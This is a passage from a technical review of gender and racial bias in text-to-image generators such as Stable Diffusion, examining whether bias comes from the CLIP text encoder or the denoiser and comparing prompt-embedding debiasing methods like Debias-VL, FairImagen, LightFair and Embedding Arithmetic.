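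The order of events supports them, but the sizes are harder to interpret, because whether the skew grows, stays the same or shrinks between the prompt embedding and the denoiser's output depends on how one measures it. In the 2.x versions, the gap in the prompt embedding is only 0.002, compared with 0.022 in version 1.4, yet the gap in the denoiser's output is almost as large as in 1.4. By that measure, the denoiser seems to add most of the skew itself. If one instead compares distances (1 minus the similarity), the masculine prompt in version 2.0 is about 10% closer to the neutral one than the feminine prompt is, both in the prompt embedding and in the denoiser's output. In version 1.4, the difference shrinks from 24% in the embedding to 12% in the output.

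The denoiser could also have learned to depict a "person" as a man from its own training images, because web collections such as LAION-400M show more men than women. The bias toward men at the later stages could therefore have arisen even with a neutral embedding.

Ordinary prompts with these similarities are also far from meeting the theorem's condition. A cosine similarity of 0.982 corresponds to a distance of about 0.19 between vectors of length 1, more than 13 times the 0.014 in the worked example.

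*LightFair* (2025) examined occupations instead of the word "person". For each of 80 occupations, the researchers averaged the CLIP embeddings of generated pictures of men in that job, did the same for women, and compared both averages with the text embedding of the neutral prompt. "CEO" was closer to the men's average and "nurse" to the women's. The 500 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the neutral prompt were more skewed when the difference between the two distances was larger.

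To test whether the denoiser changes the skew, they compared the difference in the text embeddings with the corresponding difference in the embeddings of the finished pictures. The difference was larger in the pictures, so they conclude that the denoiser amplifies the encoder's bias. But this comparison covers only six occupations, and it has the same problem of scale. Similarity between two texts and similarity between two sets of pictures are different quantities, so a difference of the same size may not mean the same thing in both.

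The researchers add that the denoiser shows very little bias when the prompt names the gender, and take this as a sign that its bias depends on the encoder's. A simpler explanation is that such a prompt leaves no gender for the denoiser to fill in, so its own bias can't appear.

They also made Stable Diffusion's pictures more balanced by retraining only the text encoder. This shows that the embedding affects the balance, but not that the bias began there. Adding "woman" to a prompt also changes the embedding, and it produces more women even if the denoiser's bias toward men came entirely from its training images.

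### When only CLIP links the words to the faces

StyleCLIP allows a cleaner test because its generator, StyleGAN2, was trained without captions and so couldn't have learned to associate the word "carpenter" with any particular appearance. If a request for a carpenter changes a person's gender, the association must come from CLIP.

Tanjim, Singh and colleagues, in *Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP-based Image Editing*, used a version of StyleCLIP that works out in advance which of the generator's internal controls, called channels, fit a description. The program takes about 100 sample pictures and turns one channel up and down in each. It records how the picture's CLIP embedding changes and compares that change with the direction the text calls for:

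$$R_c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\Delta i_c\cdot\Delta i$$

S is the set of samples, Δi_c is the change that channel c causes in the embedding, and Δi is the direction that corresponds to the text. A channel with a high score R_c moves pictures towards the description. If turning up a channel that adds facial hair makes faces more similar to "carpenter" in CLIP's space, StyleCLIP will use that channel to make someone look like a carpenter.

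StyleCLIP apparently inherits demographic bias from CLIP. Given a woman's face and the text "Face of a carpenter", it added a goatee. In other examples, it lightened the skin for "software engineer" and aged the face for "writer".

To measure such changes, the team edited 40 pictures for each of 14 occupations and ran a separate classifier on each picture before and after editing. The table gives the average change in the classifier's scores, where 0 means that the apparent attribute stayed the same.

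| Editing program | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, generator trained on faces | 0.301 | 0.109 | 0.138 |
| StyleCLIP, generator trained on pictures of people at work | 0.266 | 0.165 | 0.139 |
| InstructPix2Pix, based on Stable Diffusion | 0.351 | 0.194 | 0.125 |

For gender, a value of 0.301 corresponds to an average shift of about 21 percentage points in the probability of "male" or "female". These values don't record the direction of the change, so the evidence of stereotypes comes from the published examples. The study also didn't include a comparison with edits unrelated to work, which might shift the classifier's scores too. A generator that can draw only faces can't add a hammer or an apron, so it can follow the request only by changing the face.

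When Tanjim and colleagues removed the directions associated with gender and race from CLIP's text embedding, the change in gender fell from 0.301 to 0.236 for faces and from 0.266 to 0.169 for people at work. This suggests that some of the change came through those directions. But most of the change remained, so either the method missed part of CLIP's bias or the generator links some visual changes. For example, a channel that adds a beard may also widen the jaw.

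Of the three programs, the StyleCLIP version trained on faces best isolates CLIP's contribution to the bias. The generator trained on pictures of people at work may itself have learned that most of the plumbers in them are men. InstructPix2Pix has a denoiser trained on captioned images, so its bias, like Stable Diffusion's, could come from that training as well as from CLIP.

### Bias inside the denoiser

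Some diffusion models generate pictures without a prompt or text encoder, and these can be biased too. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied one such model alongside a text-to-image model. They cite earlier research finding that models without prompts exaggerate the gender, racial and age biases in their training data. CLIP can't be responsible for bias in a model that receives nothing from it.

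Their method, DiffLens, looks for the parts of the denoiser that determine a person's apparent gender, race or age. Like the work on CLIP's image encoder described earlier, it uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the network's activity. A classifier estimates from these features whether the picture will show, say, a man. DiffLens then calculates how much each feature contributes to that estimate as the feature rises from a baseline to its actual value. It sums these contributions over many generated pictures and selects the features with the highest totals.

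The researchers can then multiply the selected features by a constant, or add a constant to them, while the denoiser runs. This changed the mix of people in the pictures in both kinds of model, and picture quality remained good. Some features controlled finer details, such as hairstyle.

In a text-to-image model, though, such a feature may only be responding to the embedding. If the embedding of "nurse" leans towards women and activates a "female" feature in the denoiser, turning that feature down will correct the pictures even though the bias came from CLIP. The experiment therefore shows where the network determines the person's gender, but not where the bias came from. The result is clearer for the model without prompts, because no other component could have introduced the bias.

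### Does a more biased CLIP make a more biased system?

If CLIP's bias carried over in full, a system built on a more biased version of CLIP should be more biased. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this with systems that caption pictures and answer questions about them. They selected ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different amounts of measured bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only a small network between the two that converts CLIP's image embeddings into a form Phi-3 can use.

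They then calculated 28 correlations between the bias of the CLIP models and the bias of the finished systems, across different attributes, tasks and measures. Most were weak, and none was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

This is probably because training made the systems more alike. The ten embedding spaces had an average similarity of 0.940 before training and 0.994 after the small network had converted the embeddings, so little of the difference between the CLIP models remained.

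With only ten models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The measures of CLIP's bias were also unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. A poor measure of CLIP's bias will predict little about a generator's bias, even if the bias carries over.

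Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, got the opposite result with systems that use the embeddings as they are. They studied retrieval, in which a program searches for the texts closest to a picture or the pictures closest to a text. In one test, they measured whether a photograph of a person was closer to 25 very positive or 25 very negative words, then retrieved the 500 words closest to the photograph and calculated their average positivity. Over 114 such analyses, the average correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the results was 0.83.

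A high correlation is unsurprising here because both numbers come from the same cosine similarities. The correlation varied between social groups, though, and was generally higher for larger and more accurate models.

The two studies differ mainly in whether a trained component sits between CLIP and the result, and image generators differ in the same way. StyleCLIP follows CLIP's similarities directly, much like retrieval, so CLIP's bias probably reaches its pictures largely intact. Stable Diffusion's denoiser learned from millions of pictures what to draw for each embedding. This training could weaken or override a bias in the embedding, or strengthen it if the pictures contain the same stereotype. The comparison is only an analogy, because neither study generated pictures, and Ramos and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder.

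### Why a single percentage may not exist

To measure CLIP's share of the bias, researchers would have to train the same denoiser four times, once for each combination of balanced or skewed pictures with neutral or biased embeddings. The experiment with nurses and philosophers covers only biased embeddings with balanced pictures, and only for w2vNEWS.

Even the full set might not give a single answer. Suppose the four versions drew these shares of women for "nurse" (invented numbers):

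| | Neutral embeddings | Biased embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced pictures | 50% | 60% |
| Skewed pictures | 75% | 95% |

Biased embeddings add 10 points of skew if the pictures are balanced but 20 if they are skewed, because each bias reinforces the other. CLIP's share of the total 45-point skew would then be 22% or 44%, depending on which comparison one uses.

A correction can work even if we don't know how much of the bias comes from CLIP. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with training captions that named a gender, it generated a person of the same gender as in the training image 98.4% of the time. For these prompts, the information in the embedding was nearly always enough to determine the person's gender, whatever the denoiser would have generated by default.

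## How do edits to the prompt embedding work, and what do they achieve?

Editing the prompt embedding changes the text encoder's output vectors before the denoiser uses them, without changing the prompt's wording or the denoiser. To reduce demographic bias, some researchers try to make the embedding neutral so that the denoiser generates a mixture of people. Others pick a gender or race at random for each picture and shift the embedding towards it. For prompts describing one person in one occupation, neutral embeddings have usually still produced a clear majority of one gender, while picking attributes at random has come close to an even split in some tests.

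### Neutral embeddings and random attributes

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first, x, runs from −1 for clearly male to 1 for clearly female, and the second measures how strongly the text describes a nurse. "A photo of a nurse" might then be (0.6, 1), which describes a nurse and leans towards a woman. Suppose also that the denoiser draws a woman with the probability

$$P(\text{woman})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x+0.35)}}$$

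The 0.35 is a bias towards women that the denoiser learned from its own training pictures. Without it, an x of 0 would give 50% women.

| Edit | What the denoiser receives | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 1) | 98% |
| Make the embedding neutral | (0, 1) | 80% |
| Add 1.25 or −1.25 to x at random | (1.85, 1) or (−0.65, 1) | 62% (almost 100% or 23%) |

The neutral embedding is no longer biased towards women, but the denoiser still is. The random edit pushes half of the pictures towards "male" and half towards "female". A push of 1.25 outweighs the embedding's and the denoiser's bias towards women in most of the pictures meant to show men, and a push of 2 would reduce the overall share of women to 51%. The person running the generator can choose other proportions, for example by having the random edit pick "male" for only one picture in ten.

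### Removing gender with a projection

A widely tested method for making embeddings neutral comes from Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. Later studies call it Debias-VL. The researchers embed prompts that describe only the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and use these embeddings as the columns of a matrix A. They then compute

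$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a text embedding z by P₀ removes everything in z that some combination of the columns of A can reproduce.

This can remove too much, because the embedding of a whole prompt contains more than gender. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, point out that if the columns come from "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", the projection also removes "doctor". In the two-number example, "female nurse" might be (1, 1) and "male nurse" (−1, 1). Removing the direction of "female nurse" from (0.6, 1) leaves (−0.2, 0.2), which cuts the nurse component from 1 to 0.2. Removing both directions leaves (0, 0). The difference between the two prompts, (2, 0), contains only gender, so removing its direction leaves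 (0, 1).

Chuang and colleagues use such differences to calibrate their projection. They collect n pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". With qₖ for the difference between the two embeddings in pair k, they look for the matrix P that minimises

$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|P\,q_k\|^2$$

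The first term keeps P close to the original projection. The second penalises any difference that remains between the two members of a pair, and λ sets how much this counts. The solution doesn't require training:

$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}q_k\,q_k^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse matrix shrinks an embedding most in the directions where the pairs differ most. With the single pair "female nurse" and "male nurse" and a λ of 1, it divides the embedding's first number by 5 and leaves the second unchanged, so "nurse" moves from (0.6, 1) to (0.12, 1).

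For image generation, Chuang and colleagues dropped P₀ and multiplied the embedding only by the inverse matrix, because they wanted to balance the information about gender, not erase it. They calculated one matrix from 80 professions, with λ set to 500, and tested it on those and 20 others. Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 100 pictures for each profession.

The matrix worked well on the embeddings. For the 20 new professions, it reduced the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt from 0.54 to 0.16. The pictures changed much less. The study's score for gender skew, which is 0 for an even split and 0.71 if everyone has the same gender, fell from 0.412 to 0.354. This means the more common gender made up about 79% of the pictures before the edit and 75% after it. In a smaller set of pictures labelled by people, that share fell from 83% to 76%. The score for race fell from 0.528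 to 0.455. Much of the skew therefore doesn't seem to depend on the directions that the matrix shrinks.

### Removing only part of the gender

Lian and colleagues remove only the difference between the gendered prompts, and not all of it. They first have GPT-5 write several versions of each gendered prompt, such as "a man doctor" and "a masculine doctor", and average their embeddings. They then split the neutral prompt's embedding into a part that lies along the gender difference, e∥, and a part at right angles to it, e⊥. The edited embedding is

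$$u=\alpha\,\frac{e_\parallel}{\|e_\parallel\|}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\frac{e_\perp}{\|e_\perp\|}$$

where α is the amount of gender that remains. If α equals the length of e∥, the embedding stays as it was. If α is 0, no gender remains, but the embedding has moved as far from the original as this method allows. Lian and colleagues derive a formula for the point at which the fraction of gender left equals the fraction of this maximum damage. For a gender part of length 0.3, the formula gives an α of about 0.116, so the edit keeps 39% of it.

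They compared their edit with three others on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 100 pictures for each of 34 occupations. The others were the plain projection, the calibrated projection, and SFID, which finds the dimensions of the embedding that indicate gender and replaces their values with neutral ones. All four had a similar effect, reducing the average share of the more common gender from 84% to between 78% and 79%.

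The edits differed more on prompts that named a gender. For the five such prompts that each generator handled worst, unedited Stable Diffusion drew the requested gender in 75.4% of the pictures, compared with 74.6% with Lian and colleagues' edit and only 53.4% with the plain projection. Restricting the edit to the gender difference therefore kept Stable Diffusion about as likely to draw the requested gender, but did not make the pictures for neutral prompts any more balanced.

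### Projections learned from examples

A program can also learn what to remove from labelled prompts. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, start with a small set of prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer". They apply a fair version of principal component analysis, which chooses a matrix P, with columns at right angles to one another, that minimises

$$-\text{Tr}(P^\top\Sigma P)+\lambda\,\|BP\|^2$$

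Σ describes how the prompts' embeddings vary, and each row of B gives the typical direction of one group. The first term favours directions in which the embeddings vary a lot, since these hold most of the prompts' meaning, and the second term penalises directions that reveal the group. The program then multiplies the pooled embedding and each token's embedding by PPᵀ, which discards everything outside the chosen directions.

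A neutral embedding doesn't always produce men in half the pictures and women in the other half. Fu and colleagues found that it can also produce people of ambiguous gender, such as a man who looks feminine. To prevent this, they add random noise to the pooled embedding:

$$E''=E'+\varepsilon\,\delta\,\nu_g$$

E′ is the neutral embedding, and ν is the difference between group g's average embedding and the overall average. The program draws δ at random from the values found in real prompts about that group, and ε sets the strength. FairImagen first removes gender and then puts some back at random, so it combines the two approaches.

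Fu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 professions and 12 pictures for each. Their fairness score, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender, rose from 0.167 to 0.560. The share of the more common gender fell from about 92% to 72%. A generator that chose each person's gender by coin toss would score only about 0.77 with 12 pictures, so 0.77 is a fairer benchmark for the result than 1. The scores also rose as the researchers increased ε from 0 to 1, so the gain doesn't come from the neutral embedding alone.

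The corresponding score for race rose from 0.193 to 0.389. To correct both attributes at once, FairImagen treats each combination, such as "Asian women", as a separate group. This raised the gender score to 0.537 but the race score only to 0.320. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the CLIP encoder with T5 (0.572 for gender), which suggests that the method isn't specific to CLIP.

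Fair Mapping, which Li, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, places a small trained linear network between the text encoder and the denoiser. Like Debias-VL, it multiplies the embedding by a matrix, but it learns the matrix instead of computing it from a formula. A detector turns the network on or off depending on the prompt. *LightFair* rebuilt Fair Mapping from its published description and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six occupations. It reports that the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.73 to 0.46, which means the more common gender's average share fell from about 87% to 73%.

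### Subtracting gender features

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, looked for gender in the inner layers of CLIP's text encoder. To find features there, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the second-to-last layer's values for 257,478 short biographies, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 occupations.

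For each occupation, the researchers averaged the features of the men's biographies and of the women's, and took the difference:

$$\Delta h=\mu_{\text{male}}-\mu_{\text{female}},\qquad z'=z+W(\gamma\,\Delta h)$$

Here z is the encoder's value for the job word in the prompt, and W converts the features back into the encoder's numbers. The strength γ is a small negative number. For an occupation outside the 28, the program mixes the known differences, giving more weight to those most similar to the new job word.

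Wu and colleagues tested the method on 83 occupations, with ten pictures for each. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average share of the more common gender fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, which could be due to chance. Choosing the gender in each picture by coin toss would have given about 62%. SDXL improved more, by over 6%.

The formula may explain the weak result. Since Δh points from women to men and γ is negative, the edit moves every job word towards the women's average. This should help with "carpenter", but for "nurse" it would add to the existing skew. A fixed shift makes an embedding neutral only if its size and direction offset that word's bias.

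### LightFair's retrained encoder

*LightFair* changes the text encoder so that it produces a more balanced embedding in the first place. Training starts from the distances described in the previous section, between the embedding of an occupation such as "CEO" and the average embeddings of generated pictures of men and women in that job. It adjusts a small set of added parameters in the text encoder to reduce

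$$\ell_o=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

where A is the set of groups, sᵢ is the cosine distance from the embedding of "CEO" to the average picture of group i, and s̄ is the mean of these distances. The loss is 0 when "CEO" is equally far from the male and the female average.

Two further terms are meant to make pictures of each group fit their prompts equally well, and to keep the new embedding close to the pictures as a whole. The program also gives more weight to the person than to the background when it embeds the pictures. In an experiment that added these parts one by one, the gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.70 to 0.45 with all three terms, and to 0.34 when the program also emphasised the person.

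The denoiser receives the original embedding for the first quarter of the process, then switches to the new encoder's embedding. The switch is delayed because early denoising steps set the rough layout of a picture, and details such as hair and facial features appear later. Switching earlier sometimes added objects that didn't belong in the picture. If the switch came much later, the bias remained unchanged because the person's appearance was already set.

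### Do equal distances give equal frequencies?

LightFair rests on a theorem that a generator draws two groups equally often exactly when the neutral embedding is equally far from both. The proof assumes that the probability of group i is

$$P(a_i\mid e)=\frac{\exp(-d_i^2/2\rho^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-d_k^2/2\rho^2)}$$

where e is the embedding of the neutral prompt, dᵢ is its distance from the encoding of the occupation with attribute aᵢ, and ρ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. If the distances are equal, so are the probabilities, and the reverse is also true. Once one accepts the formula, there is almost nothing left to prove.

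The formula comes from stochastic neighbour embedding, a technique for visualising data, where it defines how likely one point is to choose another as its neighbour. It contains no term for what the denoiser learned. If each group also has a weight w that reflects the denoiser's own lean, the formula becomes

$$P(a_i\mid e)=\frac{w_i\exp(-d_i^2/2\rho^2)}{\sum_k w_k\exp(-d_k^2/2\rho^2)}$$

Once the distances are equal, the shares equal the weights. If the denoiser's weights are three to one towards female nurses, 75% of the nurses are women even though the embedding is centred. For an even split, "nurse" would have to lie closer to the male average, with the squared distances differing by 2ρ² ln 3.

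The proof also assumes that the generator always draws what the prompt names, and that gender and occupation are statistically independent. Assuming independence is odd for a method meant to correct a link between gender and occupation. *LightFair* defends the assumption by noting that its training pictures contain equal numbers of men and women for each occupation. A second theorem allows small deviations from independence. If knowing the occupation changes the probability of a gender by a factor within 1 ± ε, equal frequencies require the squared distances to agree to within about 4ρ²ε. In the training pictures, ε was below 0.01. But the program computes its averages from those pictures, while the denoiser learned from web images, in which nurses and CEOs are far from gender-balanced.

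Some bias remains after training. The gender gap fell from 0.73 to 0.30 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 on version 2.1, so the more common gender still made up about two-thirds of the pictures, down from 87% and 93%. With 100 pictures per occupation, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.08. The remaining gap doesn't disprove the theorem, because the other training terms and the original encoder's role in the first quarter may keep the distances from being fully equal. But a bias in the denoiser itself would also explain it.

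LightFair left a smaller gender gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than any of the 14 other methods compared, the best of which left a gap of 0.38. It also reduced the race gap from 0.54 to 0.18. The main test covers only six occupations, and the published procedure trains the encoder for a given occupation, so these figures don't show how well the correction works for occupations it wasn't trained on.

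### Adding an attribute at random

Sambandham and Schön make no attempt to find a neutral embedding. Their method, Embedding Arithmetic, adds an attribute vector to the CLIP embedding. To compute the vector for "female", they embed prompts for ten professions with and without the word and average the differences:

$$v_A=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[E(T_k\oplus A)-E(T_k)\big]$$

E is the text encoder, Tₖ is the prompt for profession k, and Tₖ ⊕ A is the same prompt with the attribute word added. The vector is then scaled to length 1. The professions include male-dominated ones, such as engineer, and female-dominated ones, such as childcare worker.

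The finished table holds 14 vectors: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations such as "black female". For each picture, the program draws an attribute according to the desired proportions and adds its vector to the embedding of the user's prompt:

$$e_{\text{target}}=e_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,v_A$$

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The method needs no training and only one extra addition per picture.

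Averaging over several professions was necessary. When Sambandham and Schön computed the vectors from "mechanic" alone, 96% of the carpenters were still men. With vectors from "childcare worker" alone, 85% of the flight attendants were still one gender. A vector from a single profession probably contains some of that profession's associations. Averaging over two or four professions, chosen to balance each other, was enough for an even split, and averaging over ten preserved the occupation best.

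### The geometry of the attribute vectors

The vectors for "male" and "female" have a positive cosine similarity, so they point partly the same way rather than in opposite directions. The vectors for different races also resemble one another. Sambandham and Schön describe the embedding space as entangled, meaning it has no separate axis for each attribute. They suggest that the gender vectors share something like "human subject".

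Because both vectors have length 1, one can split them into a shared part s and an opposing part g, which lie at right angles:

$$v_{\text{female}}=s+g,\qquad v_{\text{male}}=s-g,\qquad \|g\|^2=\frac{1-\cos(v_{\text{female}},v_{\text{male}})}{2}$$

If the cosine similarity were 0.5, for example, g would have a length of 0.5 and s a length of about 0.87. Only g distinguishes the pictures meant to show women from those meant to show men. Every picture receives s, which moves the embedding away from the original prompt without making the result more balanced. Entanglement therefore doesn't stop the method from working, but the method needs a larger push to achieve the same effect.

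Adding separate vectors approximates a combined attribute quite well. The sum of the "black" and "female" vectors, for instance, points in nearly the same direction as the vector computed from "black female", and the cosine similarity was above 0.87 for all combinations. For most combinations, the share of pictures with the intended attributes differed by less than three percentage points between the summed vector and the directly computed one. Results for "Indian female" were less accurate, perhaps because the generator's training data contained too few examples or because the classifier made more mistakes.

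### How strong a push does it take?

To find the right strength, Sambandham and Schön increased α, which sets how far the embedding moves, from 0 to 5 for two occupations with an extreme gender skew. FLUX.1-dev began to draw carpenters as women at an α of about 0.75, but nurses as men only at about 1.5. In both cases, the classifier's confidence in the new gender rose steadily with α.

The pictures still showed a carpenter or a nurse as the gender changed, but above a strength of about 3, the occupation was quickly lost. The usable range therefore runs from the strength that changes the gender to the strength that loses the occupation, and it starts at a different strength for each occupation. A strength of 1 would be enough for carpenters but too little for nurses.

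For the main test, they nevertheless used a fixed strength of 1.25. They generated 100 portraits with FLUX.1-dev for each of four professions. The table gives the gender entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone in the portraits has the same gender. The table also includes Concept Algebra, a method that intervenes in the denoising steps instead of the embedding.

| Method | Firefighter | Mechanic | Flight attendant | Nurse |
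|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Debias-VL | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Gender vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Combined gender and race vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

The gender vector produced an almost even split for three professions. For nurses, the entropy was 0.95, which means a split of about 63 to 37, close to that in the invented example. If most of the nurses were still women, and every picture pushed towards "female" showed a woman, then about three-quarters of the pictures pushed towards "male" showed a man. But Debias-VL left every nurse the same gender. A neutral embedding seems to be of little use when the denoiser's own bias is this strong.

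The combined vector also made the pictures much more racially diverse, raising the race entropy from 0.08–0.21 without a correction to 0.79–0.93. But the gender entropy for nurses was only 0.68, which corresponds to a gender split of about 82 to 18. A combined vector is the same length as a gender vector but has to change race as well, so it probably shifts gender less.

Embedding Arithmetic also preserved the occupation fairly well. Sambandham and Schön used three models to check whether each picture showed the right profession. The average score for mechanics was 0.64 without a correction, 0.61 with the gender vector and 0.52 with Debias-VL.

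On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the gender vector raised the entropy to 0.99 for firefighters and mechanics and to 0.81 for nurses. For flight attendants, the entropy reached only 0.39, which means that about 92% of the images still showed the same gender. Even an edit that directly chooses the attribute can therefore fail to override a generator's default, at least when the edit's strength is fixed.

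The evidence is also narrower than it seems, because Sambandham and Schön present all four professions as unseen, but "mechanic" is one of the ten they used to compute the vectors. They also had to adapt Debias-VL to newer generators, which may partly explain its poor results.

### Would adding a word work just as well?

A simpler way to add an attribute at random is to write it into the prompt. Fu and colleagues tested this by naming different groups in the prompts for different pictures. This gave a gender fairness score of 0.732, compared with 0.560 for FairImagen and 0.167 without a correction. They regard this method as an upper bound, because someone has to write the prompts for each case.

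For a prompt like "a photo of a nurse", however, a program can insert "male" or "female" automatically. Sambandham and Schön don't test this alternative, so it isn't clear that their vectors work better than the words they come from. One advantage of a vector is that a program can adjust its strength, for example by adding 1.5 times the vector, whereas a user can't ask for 1.5 times "male".

Both kinds of random attribute ignore whether the prompt already implies a gender. When Fu and colleagues asked for "the Pope" or "a middle ages blacksmith", naming groups at random produced some women, while FairImagen still generated mostly men. The denoiser fills in the gender that the neutral embedding leaves out, which helps when the prompt implies a gender, as with popes, but not when the gender is only a stereotype, as with nurses.

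### The same method in different papers

The effect of a given edit varies widely between studies. The table converts their different scores into the average share of the more common gender, so 50% would be ideal. It includes ITI-GEN, a 2023 method that uses example pictures to learn an addition to the prompt embedding for each group.

| Method | Tested by | Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
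| Debias-VL | Chuang and colleagues (20 new professions) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 79% | 75% |
| Debias-VL, calibrated | Lian and colleagues (34 occupations) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 84% | 79% |
| Debias-VL | *LightFair* (6 occupations) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 93% | 72% |
| Debias-VL | Wu and colleagues (83 occupations) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85% | almost 100% |
| SFID | Lian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 84% | 79% |
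| SFID | Wu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85% | 85% |
| ITI-GEN | *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87% | 70% |
| ITI-GEN | Fu and colleagues (100 professions) | Stable Diffusion 3 | 92% | 87% |

Even the uncorrected share for Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranges from 79% to 93% across studies, probably in large part because they tested different occupations. *LightFair* tested six, including strongly stereotyped ones such as CEO, nurse and taxi driver, which leave more room for improvement than a list of 34 occupations. The studies also used different classifiers to label gender.

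Adding a gender vector has had mixed results too. Fu and colleagues tested a method that, as they describe it, works much like Embedding Arithmetic. It adds the difference between gendered and neutral embeddings to the prompt's embedding. On Stable Diffusion 3, its fairness score was 0.507, which corresponds to a majority of about 75%. This is a clear improvement, but far from the nearly even splits that Sambandham and Schön found for most of their four professions. The difference could be due to using a single strength for all 100 professions, some of which are as hard to shift as "nurse".

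The worst result in the table is Debias-VL's on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the edit increased the skew. Wu and colleagues also tested prompts that named a gender, and almost every picture showed a man, even though half of the prompts asked for a woman. The edit may have shrunk the gender information so much that the word "woman" no longer had any effect and the denoiser defaulted to men. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Debias-VL produced the wrong gender for only about 9% of the prompts for men and 15% of those for women, and the more common gender made up 77% of the pictures for neutral prompts. The two versions use different text encoders, so a setting that suits one may be far too strong for the other.

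## When do edits to the prompt embedding fail, and why?

Debias-VL's failure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an extreme case, but milder edits to the prompt embedding can fail too. The denoiser may not work on an embedding that no real prompt would produce. Removing gender from an embedding leaves related associations in place, such as the one between pink and women. An edit to the pooled embedding affects everyone in the picture. Some generators also use a second text encoder, whose output the edit doesn't change.

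### Embeddings the denoiser has never seen

A denoiser learns from pictures paired with embeddings from the original text encoder, so its training doesn't determine what it should draw for an embedding that the encoder would never produce. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, argue that the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which take in the text embeddings, adapt to the original embeddings and their biases. If an edit moves the embedding for "nurse" too far, the picture may no longer show a nurse or anything else recognisable.

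The most drastic failure comes from methods that retrain CLIP's image and text encoders together to make its classifications fairer. According to *LightFair*, putting such a text encoder into Stable Diffusion often produces only noise. The text encoder remains compatible with the retrained image encoder but not with the denoiser.

Debias-VL's projection does milder damage. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it lowered an automatic rating of the pictures' visual appeal from 5.12 to 3.53 and raised a score for visual flaws from 2.24 to 2.93. *LightFair*'s retrained encoder left both scores almost unchanged. Its training penalises embeddings that move too far from pictures of the occupation, and quality fell when this penalty had too little weight. For 16 prompts from real users, about subjects such as tigers and sunflowers, the pictures were almost the same as before retraining.

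Fu and colleagues found a different problem, which is that a neutral embedding can lead the denoiser to draw a person of ambiguous gender. This doesn't always happen. With *LightFair*, a classifier was undecided about the gender of 5 of 100 doctors, compared with 6 before the edit. The researchers say this is because the denoiser, which they didn't change, has learned to draw either a man or a woman.

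### Correcting both networks

Mansi and colleagues conclude that a correction should change the text encoder and the denoiser together. Their method, CO-ALIGN, first measures how closely each network associates "nurse" with "female nurse" and "male nurse". For the text encoder, it averages the token vectors of each phrase and computes the cosine similarities between these averages.

The denoiser has no single vector for a concept, so the program constructs one. It generates a picture I of the concept c, scores it with CLIPScore, and calculates how strongly the score depends on the weights W of each attention head h:

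$$G_h(c)=\text{mean}\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{CLIPScore}(I_c,c)}{\partial W_h}\right|$$

It keeps the values more than two standard deviations above the average and sets the rest to zero. Two concepts count as similar if their pictures depend on the same heads.

Training then changes each network until "nurse" is equally close to both gendered versions. For this, the program gives every concept j a rank R by its closeness to "nurse":

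$$R_j=\frac{1+\sum_k S\big((a_k-a_j)/\tau\big)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of concepts, aⱼ is the similarity between concept j and "nurse", and the function S maps clearly positive numbers to almost 1 and clearly negative ones to almost 0. The sum therefore roughly counts the concepts that are closer to "nurse" than j is. The constant τ sets how sharply the program distinguishes between similar values. The training target gives "female nurse" and "male nurse" the same rank, and a penalty keeps their representations close to the original ones. Training took about five minutes for the text encoder and three hours for the denoiser on one graphics processor.

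### Does CO-ALIGN prevent incoherent pictures?

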